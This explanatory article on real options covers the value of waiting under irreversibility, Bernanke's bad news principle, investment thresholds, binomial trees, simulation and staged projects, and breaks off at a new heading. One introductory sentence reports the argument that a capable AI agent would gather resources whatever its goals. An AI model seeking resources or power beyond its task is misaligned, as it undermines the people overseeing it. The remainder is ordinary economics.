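# Real options: the value of keeping choices open under uncertainty, and whether it can replace foresight

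## What a real option is and why it has value

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a later action on a real project, such as building a plant, enlarging it, closing it, or selling the site. It is called "real" to distinguish it from a financial option, which is a contract giving its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Most real options are not set out in a contract. A firm may have one because it owns a patent or a mineral lease, or because its know-how and reputation let it start something that other firms could not. The firm keeps the option until it takes the action, which is called exercising the option, or can no longer choose to take it.

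Economists have worked on the theory since the 1970s. Its central claim is that the right to act later has a value of its own when the action is irreversible, meaning that the firm cannot recover most or all of the cost, and when the firm will know more later. A firm that acts today gives up that value and should count it as a cost. Because the value also grows with uncertainty, the idea has spread well beyond corporate finance. It seems to let people do well without predicting anything, by keeping enough choices open and picking the best one once it is clear. Some writers on artificial intelligence use a related argument to predict that a capable agent would gather resources whatever its final goals were. How far either idea holds up depends on where the value comes from, which the example of a factory that makes one widget a year can show.

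### The widget factory

The example is a standard one. Siddiqui, in *TIØ 1*, a set of lecture slides on investment in energy markets, works it with these figures, and Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, with exactly half of them. A firm can build a factory for $1,600. The factory goes up instantly, makes one widget a year for ever and costs nothing to run. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to 300 or to 100, with equal chance, and it will stay there for good. The discount rate is 10%, so 110 next year counts as 100 today. (That is the risk-free rate, and Pindyck justifies it by assuming that the firm's owners can diversify the risk in the widget price away.)

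The usual way to judge the project is its net present value (NPV): expected future receipts minus costs, each discounted to today. The expected price is 200 in every year. The first widget brings in 200 at once, and 200 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today. So

$$\text{NPV} = -1600 + 200 + 2000 = 600.$$

The rule that business schools teach is to invest when the NPV is positive, and 600 is comfortably positive.

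The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price has gone up. Half the time the price goes up, and the firm pays 1,600 a year from now, which is 1,455 in today's money, and gets 300 a year for ever, worth 3,000 today. Otherwise it doesn't build and pays nothing.

$$\tfrac12\left(3000 - 1455\right) = 773.$$

Waiting is worth 773 and building now is worth 600. The difference of 173 is the option value, the amount that being able to decide later adds to the project's worth compared with having to decide now. Siddiqui also expresses this value in terms of the building cost. A firm that could build only this year, for 1,600, would be exactly as well off as one that could build in either year for 1,980.

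It helps to split both plans by what happens to the price.

| Plan | Price rises to 300 | Price falls to 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,600 | −400 | 600 |
| Wait, and build only if the price rises | 1,545 | 0 | 773 |

In the good case, the firm that waited keeps nearly all of the gain. It ends up 55 worse off, because it missed the first year's revenue of 200 but saved 145 by paying for the investment a year later. In the bad case, it avoids the whole loss of 400 by never building.

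For the same reason, more uncertainty makes the option more valuable. Suppose next year's price will be either 350 or 50. The expected price is still 200 and building now is still worth 600, but the loss the firm can avoid by waiting is bigger.

| Next year's price | Build now | Best plan that waits | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or 150 | 600 | 545 | 0 |
| 300 or 100 | 600 | 773 | 173 |
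| 350 or 50 | 600 | 1,023 | 423 |

The top row of this table shows plenty of uncertainty, with prices of 250 or 150, but no option value. A factory selling widgets at 150 is worth 1,650 next year, a little more than it costs, so the firm would build at either price. Waiting a year would cost it money without changing its decision.

A riskier market can therefore make a firm more valuable but less active. Pindyck interprets the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s this way. Oil prices fell and future prices became more uncertain, yet the companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them.

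The value of waiting doesn't come from disliking risk. Siddiqui checks this by letting the firm hedge. The firm builds today and also sells futures contracts for 11 widgets, deliverable next year at 200 each. If the price rises, the factory is worth 3,300 next year and the firm loses 1,100 on the contracts. If the price falls, the factory is worth 1,100 and the contracts bring in 1,100. The firm has 2,200 either way and bears no risk, yet the NPV of building today is still 600 and waiting is still worth 773. The hedge moves money from the good case to the bad one, but if the price falls, the firm still owns a factory it would rather not have built.

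The same 773 comes out of the method that traders use to price a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Take the opportunity to build, whose unknown value today is $F_0$, and sell 8.5 widgets short alongside it. Next year, at a price of 300, the opportunity is worth 3,300 − 1,600 = 1,700 and the short position stands at −2,550. At a price of 100 the opportunity is worthless and the short position stands at −850. The total is −850 in both cases, so the package carries no risk and must earn 10%. Whoever holds widgets wants a 10% return too, and since the expected price is flat, the short seller has to pay them 20 a widget, or 170 in all. That leaves

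$$-850 - (F_0 - 1700) - 170 = 0.1\,(F_0 - 1700),$$

and $F_0$ is 773.

### Why only the bad news counts

The wider spread in the example raises the high price from 300 to 350 and cuts the low price from 100 to 50. The increase in option value comes entirely from the cut in the low price. If the high price rises to 400 and the low price stays at 100, building now is worth 1,100 and waiting is worth 1,273. The gap is 173, the same as before the spread widened. If the high price stays at 300 and the low price falls to 50, building now is worth 350 and waiting is worth 773, so the gap grows to 423.

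This is because the firm owns the factory when the price rises whether it builds now or waits, and it earns the same income from then on (see the "price rises" column of the first table). That income cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the small cost of the delay and the loss the firm avoids by waiting if things go badly.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) turns this into a general rule for an investor who can, each period, either commit to an irreversible project or wait for more information. The investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will show the commitment to have been a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. For the widget firm, delay costs 55. If it builds now and the price falls, it will have paid 1,600 for something worth 1,100, a loss of 500 next year, or 455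 in today's money. The price has a one-half chance of falling, so the expected loss is 227. This is more than 55, so the firm should wait. Without rounding, the difference is 173, the option value calculated earlier.

By the time Bernanke published the work in a journal, in 1983, he had a name for the point: the bad news principle. Siddiqui's algebra makes it visible. Let the price rise by some proportion with probability $q$, or else fall by a proportion $d$. Then the price today above which the firm should build at once is

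$$P^* = \frac{1600}{11}\cdot\frac{0.1 + (1-q)}{0.1 + (1-q)(1-d)}.$$

The critical price does not depend on the size of the possible rise. It is 249 if the price could fall by 50% and 388 if it could fall by 75%. At a widget price of $P$, the finished factory is worth $11P$, so the investment threshold, the project value at which investing now becomes better than waiting, rises from about 2,740 to about 4,270. The factory costs 1,600 in both cases. If the price can move again in the second year by the same proportions, the critical price for a 50% fall rises from 249 to 301, because the possibility of a second fall makes waiting more valuable.

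The size of the good news has no bearing on whether to build now or next year, though its probability does, as the $q$ in the formula shows. The size still matters a great deal to what the project is worth, and someone buying the opportunity would pay much more for it if the high price were 400. The principle also holds only if the high price is high enough for the firm to want to build when it comes.

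The cancelling does not depend on there being only two possible future prices. Maoz (2004) shows this in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, using a model in which profit steps up or down every period for ever. The same income still cancels, because a firm that enters now and a firm that waits for good news both collect whatever the project earns after that news comes. The firm is therefore weighing the profits it would earn in the meantime against the saving from paying the entry cost later. A somewhat surprising implication is that if a government caps the product's price above the level at which firms would enter, the cap lowers the value of every project in the industry, but firms still enter at the same price as before.

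Bernanke also concluded that a project with a small positive NPV may be worth starting today while one with a very large NPV should wait. In the widget example, if the price were certain to be 150 forever, the factory would have an NPV of 50, and the firm should build it now because waiting would reduce that to 45. The firm should wait to build the risky factory, even though its NPV is 600. NPV is a good test when a firm must invest now or never, but the firm in the example can also invest later.

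Bernanke wanted to explain the business cycle. He imagined a country that imports its energy from suppliers who have just formed a cartel that may or may not last. Firms can put their resources into machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it. Machines look better than idle resources in every period, but investment can still collapse because firms may find out next year that they bought the wrong kind.

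### Three tests for option value

Flexibility is worth paying for, or a decision worth delaying, only if three conditions hold: the step is irreversible, informative news will arrive, and the right to act lasts through the wait. The widget factory meets all three, and removing them one at a time shows why each matters.

The value of waiting depends on irreversibility. If the builder would take the factory back next year for the full 1,600, the firm should build at once. If the price rises, the firm has a net gain of 1,600, as before. If the price falls, it earns 200 in the first year and recovers 1,455 in today's money, which leaves it 55 ahead. The average gain is 827, against 773 for waiting. The right to wait adds nothing because the firm can still reverse its decision after building. But the refund has to be nearly complete. Building now beats waiting only if the firm gets back more than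 1,480 of its 1,600, so a loss of 8% on resale is enough to make waiting the better plan.

Losses of that size are common. Pindyck's examples include a steel plant, which only another steel company can use, and steel companies will not pay much for it when demand for steel has dropped. Money spent on advertising cannot be recovered. Office equipment and trucks are useful to anybody but still sell for well below their purchase price, because buyers cannot tell a good second-hand machine from a bad one. Hiring is also partly irreversible, because it costs money to recruit, train and dismiss people.

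The value of waiting also depends on news arriving before the firm must commit. Suppose the firm can postpone building but must commit next year before it sees the price. It then takes the same gamble a year late, and 600 a year late is worth only 545 today. Uncertainty by itself gives no reason to wait. Bernanke says explicitly that uncertainty nobody expects to shrink soon should not affect the decision, which rules out many arguments for delay that only point to how uncertain everything is. The news must also be able to change what the firm does, and with prices of 250 and 150 it could not.

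Waiting can be worth more than building now whether the uncertainty is about prices, costs or interest rates. If the widget price is fixed at 200 and next year's building cost is equally likely to be 2,400 or 800, building now is worth 600 and waiting is worth 636. Siddiqui gives an example with interest rates, for a factory that costs 2,000. At a steady 10%, building now is worth 200 and waiting is worth 182. If the rate is going to move to 15% or 5%, building now is worth 806 and waiting is worth 1,000. The kind of uncertainty matters less than whether the firm can get the information without building. It can learn next year's widget price by waiting, but it may learn the true cost of a new kind of reactor only by building one. In that case, as Siddiqui notes, it may be better to start the first phase in order to learn.

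Finally, waiting has value only if the firm keeps the right to act later. If the offer closes tonight, the firm must choose between 600 and nothing, so it should build. Pindyck's examples are a patent or mineral lease about to expire, and a market with room for one firm that a competitor is about to enter. Usually the firm might lose the opportunity by waiting but isn't certain to. It gets its 773 only if the opportunity is still there next year, so if the chance of losing it is more than about 22%, waiting is worth less than 600.

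Passing all three tests means that waiting has a benefit to weigh against the cost of delay, but building now can still be worth more. For example, if the price today is 260, with the same possible moves of 50% up or down, building is just as irreversible and the news just as informative, yet building now is worth 1,260 and waiting is worth 1,223.

### Kinds of real option

Waiting to build is the most familiar kind of real option. Çetinkaya and Thiele's survey *Real Options* (2014) reports a classification by the finance scholar Lenos Trigeorgis, and most later lists closely resemble it. The main kinds are these.

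- The option to defer: an oil company holds a lease and starts drilling only once the price of oil justifies the well.
- The option to stage: a drug developer pays for one trial at a time, and stops paying after a bad result.
- The option to expand: a retailer opens a single shop abroad, and opens ten more if people turn up.
- The option to abandon: a mining company closes a mine that has stopped paying and sells the equipment.
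- The option to switch: an electricity company runs a station that burns either oil or gas, and buys whichever is cheaper.

Most of these options are rights to invest money. The option to abandon is a right to take some out, so it corresponds to a put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price. A single project often contains several options. Trigeorgis treats a staged project as a chain of options to abandon, one at each point where the next payment is due.

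Flexibility of this sort usually costs something up front, often in lost economies of scale. Siddiqui gives the example of an electricity company whose demand grows by 100 megawatts a year. It can build one 200-megawatt coal plant for $180 million, or 100-megawatt oil plants for $100 million each as it needs them. Running costs per 100 megawatts are $19 million a year for coal and $20 million for oil. For the first 200 megawatts, the present value of all costs is $579 million with the coal plant and $611 million with two oil plants, so coal is cheaper. Now suppose that after a year the running cost of oil will either rise to $30 million or fall to $10 million, with equal probability. The company can build one oil plant today and wait to see the new cost before choosing the second, which will be another oil plant if the cost has fallen and a coal plant if it has risen. That plan costs $555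 million, after a credit for the half of the late coal plant that will serve the following year's growth. Starting with the small oil plant is now the cheapest plan, even though the expected running cost of oil hasn't changed.

Firms seem to differ widely in how often they have such choices. Çetinkaya and Thiele reproduce a 1997 survey in which J. S. Busby and C. G. C. Pitts asked finance officers about the flexibility in their capital projects. Thirty per cent said they could postpone more than four-fifths of their projects, while 21 per cent said they could postpone a fifth or fewer. The option to abandon a project was much rarer, and about half of the officers found it in no more than a fifth of projects. These are recollections, and officers may differ in what they count as being able to postpone, but the answers vary too widely to assume that every project comes with the option to wait.

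### Where the idea came from

Environmental economists made the argument before students of corporate investment did. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on developments that destroy something permanently. *Mining with Environmental Risk* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015) traces the concept in part to a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho. A cost-benefit analysis favoured the dam, even after allowing for uncertainty. But it did not account for the loss of any chance to enjoy the river later, including the chance to act on what people might learn about its worth.

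Arrow and Fisher called the missing item quasi-option value. The OECD defines it for cost-benefit analysts as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. They added "quasi" because Burton Weisbrod had already used "option value" in 1964 for what people would pay to keep a park or a railway line available in case they later wanted to use it. Unlike Weisbrod's option value, quasi-option value doesn't depend on people being averse to risk.

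Costello and Kolstad emphasize that quasi-option value is only a small reason to delay a project. A dam whose expected benefits far exceed its costs should still go ahead, since each year of waiting loses a year of benefits. They argue that mines are different because delay can cost the owner nothing. In Harold Hotelling's classic theory of exhaustible resources, the profit on a unit of ore rises over time at the discount rate, so the owner of a mine that is only just worth opening loses nothing by leaving it shut. Their opening example is an imaginary gold deposit that would yield a profit of 50 billion, with a 1% chance of 51 billion in environmental damage. By Bernanke's rule, the benefit of waiting is a 1% chance of avoiding a 1 billion loss, which is worth 10 million. That is enough to justify waiting if delay costs nothing, though it would be far too little if waiting meant losing the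 return on a 50 billion profit. Costello and Kolstad had in mind the Pebble Mine in Alaska, a very large deposit of gold and copper in the same area as a globally important salmon fishery. How well the argument applies to real mines depends on whether prices rise as Hotelling's theory predicts.

In finance, work on real options began with the pricing of share options, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes worked out in 1973. Stewart Myers introduced the term "real options" in 1977, in a paper about what determines how much companies borrow. He argued that part of a company's market value consists of opportunities it has not yet taken up, that these are in effect call options, and that a company borrows less when more of its value lies in them. In 1986 Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel asked when a firm should pay an irreversible cost to acquire a project whose value varies randomly, and treated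 the opportunity as a call option with no expiry date. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* drew this work together in 1994, and much of the later literature uses its models.

That left economists with two option values. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the Arrow-Fisher-Henry value was distinct from the one in Bernanke's article, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later examined how the two were related. In the widget factory example, a firm that waits without learning the price has 545, and a firm that waits and learns it has 773. The difference of 227 is the quasi-option value, which is what the information is worth to a firm that has already decided to wait. Option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense compares waiting with building today, so it subtracts the 55 that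 the delay costs, leaving 173 as the net benefit of waiting.

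## How to calculate when to stop waiting and invest

The widget firm had to wait only a year, because all the uncertainty about the price ended then. For most projects the uncertainty never ends. The price of copper will be about as uncertain next year as it is today, so a firm that waits for certainty will never invest. It needs a rule for how good the project has to look before it should stop waiting. The usual starting point is the model in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982).

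### The model

A firm can pay a fixed cost $I$ at any time to receive a project worth $V$, the present value of everything the project will earn from that day on. The firm can't recover the cost once it pays, its right to invest never expires, and nobody else can take the project. The firm knows the current $V$ but not its future values.

McDonald and Siegel assume that $V$ follows geometric Brownian motion, the process that option traders usually assume for share prices. Over each short interval, $V$ changes by a percentage equal to a steady drift plus a random shock, drawn from a bell curve and independent of earlier shocks. Because the shocks are percentages, $V$ can get very small but never reaches zero. The shocks accumulate, so the range of likely values widens roughly with the square root of time. Suppose $V$ is 100 today and has no drift, and its volatility (the standard deviation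 of its yearly proportional change, written $\sigma$) is 20%. Then $V$ has about a two-in-three chance of being between 80 and 120 a year from now, and about the same chance of being between 62 and 138 four years from now.

The payout rate $\delta$ measures the cost of waiting in this model. The owner of a finished project earns a return partly as income and partly as growth in the project's value, $V$. In Pindyck's example of an apartment building, the income is the rent. A firm that holds only the right to build can still benefit from the growth by building later, but it loses the rent for the years it waits. The payout rate is that lost income as a share of $V$. If the interest rate $r$ is 4% and the project pays out 4%, the whole return comes as income and $V$ has no expected growth. In general, the expected growth rate of $V$ is $r-\delta$.

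Like the widget example, this model assumes that the owners can diversify away the project's risk. It also gives the right price for the option if some traded asset moves exactly with $V$, because the firm can then hedge. If neither condition holds, Pindyck shows that the same equations work with a discount rate the firm chooses, though no theory determines the correct rate. Çetinkaya and Thiele report a 2004 result by Henderson that an imperfect hedge lowers both the value of the option and the investment threshold.

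### Deriving the threshold

Call the value of the right $F(V)$. While the firm waits, the right pays no income, so its whole return has to come from growth in $F$, and that growth must average $rF$ a year. It has two sources. As $V$ drifts, $F$ moves with it. And $F$ curves upwards, so a 10% rise in $V$ adds more to it than a 10% fall takes away, which means that random movement in $V$ raises $F$ on average even if $V$ itself goes nowhere. Writing $F'$ for the slope of $F$ and $F''$ for the rate at which the slope changes,

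$$\tfrac12\sigma^2V^2F'' + (r-\delta)VF' = rF.$$

The first term is the gain from curvature and the middle term is the drift. The short-selling argument used to value the widget factory leads to the same equation, but here the firm has to keep adjusting the short position as $V$ moves.

A power of $V$ solves it. Put $F = AV^b$, where $A$ and $b$ are constants. Then $VF' = bF$ and $V^2F'' = b(b-1)F$, so $F$ cancels and leaves

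$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\,b(b-1) + (r-\delta)\,b - r = 0.$$

This quadratic has one negative root and, as long as $\delta$ is positive, one root above 1. The negative root would make the right more valuable the closer $V$ came to zero, which is absurd, so $b$ is the other one:

$$b = \frac12 - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}.$$

That leaves $A$ and the threshold $V^*$ to find, and two conditions at the threshold are enough to find them. The first is value matching. On the day it invests, the firm gives up the right and gets a project worth $V^*$ for $I$, so $AV^{*b} = V^* - I$. The other, smooth pasting, requires the value of the right to have the same slope there as the gain from investing. That slope is 1, so $bAV^{*\,b-1} = 1$. Multiplying this by $V^*$ and substituting the value-matching condition gives $b(V^*-I) = V^*$,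 and therefore

$$V^* = \frac{b}{b-1}\,I, \qquad A = \frac{V^*-I}{V^{*b}}.$$

Value matching is just accounting, but it is less obvious why the slopes should agree. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) derives the same threshold in a way that makes the reason easier to see. The firm can pick any threshold, and the problem is to find the best one. A higher threshold brings a bigger gain, but later. Suppose $I$ and today's $V$ are both 100, $r$ and $\delta$ are both 4%, and volatility is 20%, which makes $b$ equal to 2. One dollar paid on the day $V$ first reaches some higher level $C$ is worth $(100/C)^2$ dollars today.

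| Invest when $V$ reaches | Gain on that day | Worth today of 1 paid that day | Worth today of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25.0 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22.2 |
| 400 | 300 | 0.06 | 18.8 |

The best threshold is 200, as the formula gives. Smooth pasting is the condition that the value in the last column is at its maximum, where a small change in the threshold barely changes it. The third column also accounts for the chance that $V$ never reaches the threshold. Without drift, a project worth 100 has an even chance of ever being worth 200, so half the time the firm never builds.

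The best choice doesn't depend on where $V$ starts. If $V$ started at 120, every figure in the last two columns, apart from the top row, would be 1.44 times as large, and 200 would still be best. This matters because otherwise the firm would keep changing its mind as $V$ moved.

Dixit and colleagues point out that a firm deciding when to invest faces the same problem as a monopolist setting a price. A higher price earns more on each sale but loses some sales. The monopolist's best markup, as a share of the price, is one divided by the elasticity of demand. Similarly, the investing firm's best markup, $(V^*-I)/V^*$, is $1/b$.

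### What the numbers say about NPV

With $r$ and $\delta$ both at 4%, the formula gives these thresholds.

| Volatility | $b$ | Threshold $V^*/I$ | Value of the right when $V = I$, as a share of $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 | 13% |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 | 36% |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 | 45% |

The NPV rule amounts to a threshold of 1.00 in every row. These volatilities are not extreme, since McDonald and Siegel put the yearly standard deviation of the whole stock market's return at 20%, and Pindyck thinks many single projects vary more than that. A firm that follows the formula in the second row turns down a project that costs 100 and is worth 150, even though its NPV is 50. The right to build it later is worth $150^2/400 = 56$, so the full cost of building now is the 100 the firm pays plus the 56 it gives up, or 156, which is more than the project is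 worth.

McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb is that the threshold is exactly twice the cost when $V$ has no expected growth and its variance ($\sigma^2$) equals the interest rate. In the published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986) assume risk-averse, well-diversified investors and again find that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Each threshold in the table also implies a required return. A project worth 200 that pays out 4% earns 8 in its first year, so a threshold of 2.00 means the firm should require a first-year income of 8% on the 100 it spends, when money costs it 4%. At 40% volatility, it should require about 15%.

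A rough estimate of the threshold gives the firm most of the benefit of an exact one. At a $V$ of 180, building now gains 80 and the right is worth 81, so building slightly early costs only 1. Building at 150 costs 6, and building at 100, where the NPV is zero, costs 25, the right's whole value. Most of the loss comes from using the NPV rule's threshold of 1.

Growth in $V$ can also explain part of the gap between $V^*$ and $I$. Suppose $\sigma$ is zero and $V$ grows steadily at 2% a year, with $r$ at 4% and $\delta$ at 2%. The firm should still wait until $V$ reaches $rI/\delta$, which is twice the cost, because until then delaying the payment of $I$ saves more than the firm loses in income from the project. Before attributing a firm's delay in starting a profitable project to uncertainty, an observer should check whether the project's value is growing each year.

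### Payout rates and interest rates

The payout rate has a large effect on the threshold. These figures keep volatility at 20% and the interest rate at 4%.

| Payout rate | Threshold $V^*/I$ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.37 |
| 2% | 3.41 |
| 4% | 2.00 |
| 8% | 1.39 |
| 12% | 1.23 |

At a payout rate of zero, the firm would never invest, since it would lose nothing by waiting and would keep the option to invest. As the payout rate rises, the threshold slowly approaches the project's cost and the NPV rule becomes nearly right. McDonald and Siegel calculate that even when a project's value is falling by 25% a year, a firm may do best to wait until the project is worth up to 20% more than it costs.

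The effect of higher interest rates on the threshold depends on what else changes. If $r$ rises from 4% to 6% at 20% volatility and the payout rate stays at 4%, the threshold rises from 2.00 to 2.37, because the firm gains more by putting off the payment. This is the case Pindyck describes. If the project's expected growth stays at zero instead, the payout rate also has to rise to 6%, and the threshold falls to 1.77. McDonald and Siegel prefer this second comparison for real projects, because a change in interest rates gives no reason for a project's value to grow faster. A claim about whether higher rates make firms wait longer therefore needs to state whether it holds the payout rate or expected growth fixed.

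The threshold still has a formula if the building cost also moves randomly. McDonald and Siegel show that the firm should then watch the ratio $V/I$ rather than the difference, because doubling both $V$ and $I$ should double the value of the option to invest. The relevant volatility is therefore that of the ratio. Suppose $V$ and the cost each have a volatility of 20% and no expected growth, and the interest rate is 4%. If they move independently, the threshold for the ratio is 2.62. If their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for an oil firm whose drilling costs follow the oil price, the threshold is only 1.37, because a fall in the oil price reduces both the value of a well and the cost of drilling it.

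Geometric Brownian motion is a strong assumption, because it implies that a project whose value has doubled is as likely as any other to double again. For many commodities and durable goods, it is more natural to assume that high values attract new supply and then fall back. Dixit and colleagues work out this case, called mean reversion. With an interest rate of 5%, a volatility of 20%, and a building cost equal to the level that $V$ tends to return to, the threshold without mean reversion is 1.86 times the cost. At the speed of mean reversion in their example, it drops to about 1.46, because a firm that sees $V$ well above normal should invest before it falls back.

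A floor under the value $V$ also changes the threshold for investing. Saphores (2002), in *Barriers and Optimal Investment*, finds that the standard threshold is too high if $V$ stays at the floor for good once it reaches it, and too low if $V$ bounces back. The first case resembles a market that disappears when demand gets too low, which makes waiting riskier. The second can arise when a government props up a price, and waiting is then safer than the standard model implies.

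### When the right runs out

Most rights to invest eventually end. The formula still works if the end could come at any time. McDonald and Siegel give the example of an innovator who has not yet launched a product when somebody else's newer one makes it worthless. If the chance of this is $\lambda$ a year, the firm discounts the right at $r+\lambda$ and leaves the drift of $V$ unchanged, so $2r$ becomes $2(r+\lambda)$ under the square root. In the case where the threshold was 2.00, a 10% chance each year that the right becomes worthless lowers the threshold to 1.46.

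The threshold is harder to calculate for a right with a fixed end date, such as a patent or a lease, because it falls as the date gets closer and nobody has found an exact formula for it. On the last day, waiting is no longer possible, so the NPV rule is correct. An approximation that Giovanni Barone-Adesi and Robert Whaley published in 1987, which Çetinkaya and Thiele mention for its speed, gives a threshold of about 1.7 times the cost with five years left and 1.4 times with one year left, again with $r$ and $\delta$ at 4% and volatility at 20%.

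The standard way to get such numbers is a binomial tree, which replaces the continuous movement of $V$ with a series of steps up or down. In a small example, a firm can build a project for 100 now, after one year or after two years, when the option expires. The project is worth 120 today. Each year its value is multiplied by either 1.25 or 0.8, which is a volatility of about 22%. The interest rate and the payout rate are both 4%.

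The firm needs weights for the two branches, which finance writers call risk-neutral probabilities. A finished project has to earn 4% in total, and it already pays out 4% as income, so its value cannot grow on average. The weight $w$ on the upward branch therefore satisfies $1.25w + 0.8(1-w) = 1$, which gives 4/9 for the upward branch and 5/9 for the downward branch. As Çetinkaya and Thiele stress, the actual chances of a rise or a fall do not appear in the calculation. Today's value of 120 already reflects any optimism about the project.

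The calculation runs backwards from the last date. At each point, or node, the firm compares the gain from investing, $V-100$, with the value of waiting, which is the weighted average of the values at the next two nodes, divided by 1.04. *Real Options Valuation*, an online teaching page, gives the same rule for a tree with any number of steps.

| Year | $V$ | Invest | Wait | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
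| 2 | 187.5 | 87.5 | | 87.5 |
| 2 | 120 | 20 | | 20 |
| 2 | 76.8 | −23.2 | | 0 |
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 48.1 | 50 |
| 1 | 96 | −4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0 | 120 | 20 | 25.9 | 25.9 |

For example, waiting at the node worth 96 gives $(4/9 \times 20)/1.04 = 8.5$, and waiting today gives $(4/9 \times 50 + 5/9 \times 8.5)/1.04 = 25.9$. Building now would gain the firm only 20, so it should wait. If the value rises to 150 next year, the firm should build then, because the project would be worth building at either value that could follow and another year's news would not change the decision.

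The same tree gives the threshold at each date. The firm should build at any $V$ above 100 when the right is about to expire, above 123 with a year left, and above 145 with two years left. These thresholds are lower than those for a firm that could invest on any day, because this firm must either invest now or wait a whole year. Analysts shorten the steps to weeks or days to get closer to the continuous model. They can also solve the differential equation for $F$ directly on a grid of values and dates, a method known as finite differences. Çetinkaya and Thiele note that the simplest form of this method is much the same as a tree.

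### Simulation

A tree becomes unmanageably large when several things are uncertain at once. A tree of 100 steps ends in 101 nodes with one uncertain value, but in about a million with three, such as a price, a cost and an exchange rate. Trees are also hard to use when the payoff depends on the path $V$ takes and not just on where it ends up, for instance when a mine's remaining ore depends on how much the firm dug in earlier years.

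Simulation handles both. A computer generates thousands of possible futures, or paths, and averages the results. An extra source of uncertainty only adds another random number at each step. But plain simulation cannot value a right that the firm may use early. Lyuu (2024) explains why in his lecture slides at National Taiwan University. At each date, the firm has to estimate what waiting is worth on average, using only what it knows then, and a single path shows only one outcome of waiting.

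Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, solve this by estimating the value of waiting from all the paths together. The computer starts at the last date and records the firm's gain on each path. It then goes back one date, takes the paths on which investing would be profitable, and fits a curve by least squares to predict the discounted gain from waiting, given $V$ on that date. If investing immediately would gain more than the curve predicts for waiting, the firm invests, and the computer replaces the later gain on that path with the immediate one. It repeats this for every earlier date. The average discounted gain over all paths is the estimated value of the right to invest.

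In effect, the curve does the job of the weighted average at a node of the tree, and it can have several inputs, such as a price and a cost. *Leave-one-out least squares Monte Carlo algorithm* (2018) explains that methods of this type are practical because computing time grows only in proportion to the number of paths and the number of dates on which the firm can act. They do introduce some error, because the average varies from run to run and a badly fitting curve makes the simulated firm invest at the wrong times. Using more paths won't correct the bad timing.

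The LSMRealOptions software guide, *Valuing American and Real Options Through Least-Squares Monte Carlo Simulation*, applies the method to an invented project. A plant sells 10,000 units a year at a price that starts at 36, grows by 6% a year on average and has a volatility of 20%. Running it costs 360,000 a year whatever the price. Building it takes six months and costs 100,000, falling by 1% a year. The firm can start building in any month, the interest rate is 5%, and all income stops after ten years. With 20,000 simulated paths, building at once is worth 848,000 and building at the best time is worth 946,000. The difference of 98,000 has a standard error of about 3,000, so the firm should clearly wait.

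The firm should wait even though the NPV is more than eight times the building cost, which looks odd next to the thresholds above. The reason is that in this version of the example the firm cannot shut the plant, so building it also commits the firm to running costs worth about 2.7 million today, far more than the 100,000 building cost. The plant's sales are worth only about 1.3 times the two costs combined. A ratio of value to cost means little unless one knows which costs the firm can no longer avoid after investing.

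The guide finds the threshold with simulation by rerunning the calculation with different starting prices until waiting is worth no more than investing at once. That takes many simulations to produce one number, so a tree is better when it can handle the problem. Trees suit problems with one uncertain value and a known end date, and they make it easy to check each decision by hand. Simulation is for problems with three or more uncertain quantities, or with payoffs that depend on the past. The formula needs the most assumptions but takes only a minute to use, so it is often a good first check of whether the project is near the threshold.

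## How to value staging, abandonment and restarting

The thresholds so far apply when a firm pays for a project once and keeps it forever. But firms usually pay for large projects in stages, can stop partway, and can often sell or close what they have built. These options can be valuable enough to make an otherwise bad project worth starting.

### Paying in stages

A project costs 100 and has a 30% chance of being worth 300. Otherwise it is worth nothing. A firm that commits the whole 100 today has an expected loss of 10 (0.3 × 300 − 100 = −10), so it should turn the project down.

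Now suppose the firm can spend 20 of the 100 on a trial that reveals whether the project will work, and pay the other 80 only if it will. Leaving aside the delay, the project is worth

$$-20 + 0.3\,(300-80) = 46.$$

The total cost and the odds are unchanged. The improvement of 56 is the 80 the firm saves if the project fails, multiplied by the 70% chance of failure.

Real trials are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time, for good projects and bad ones alike. Out of 100 projects, 30 would work and 24 of those would pass the trial, but so would 14 of the 70 that would not work. The firm therefore pays the 80 in 38% of cases and gets the 300 in 24%, so the project is worth −20 + 72 − 30.4 = 21.6.

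If the trial is no better than a coin flip, the project's value goes back to −10. The firm should then ignore the result and continue, because spending the remaining 80 gives it a 30% chance of 300, which is worth 90 whatever the trial shows. Acting on the result would lower the project's value to −15. With these figures, the trial has to be right about 62% of the time for the project to break even. Below about 54%, the firm should continue whatever the result, so the trial adds no value.

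Staging adds value through the information each stage brings, so splitting the cost into instalments is not enough. One way to judge a staged plan is to ask what result at the end of each stage would make the firm stop. If no result would, the plan is a single commitment and its value is the plain NPV.

### The right to sell

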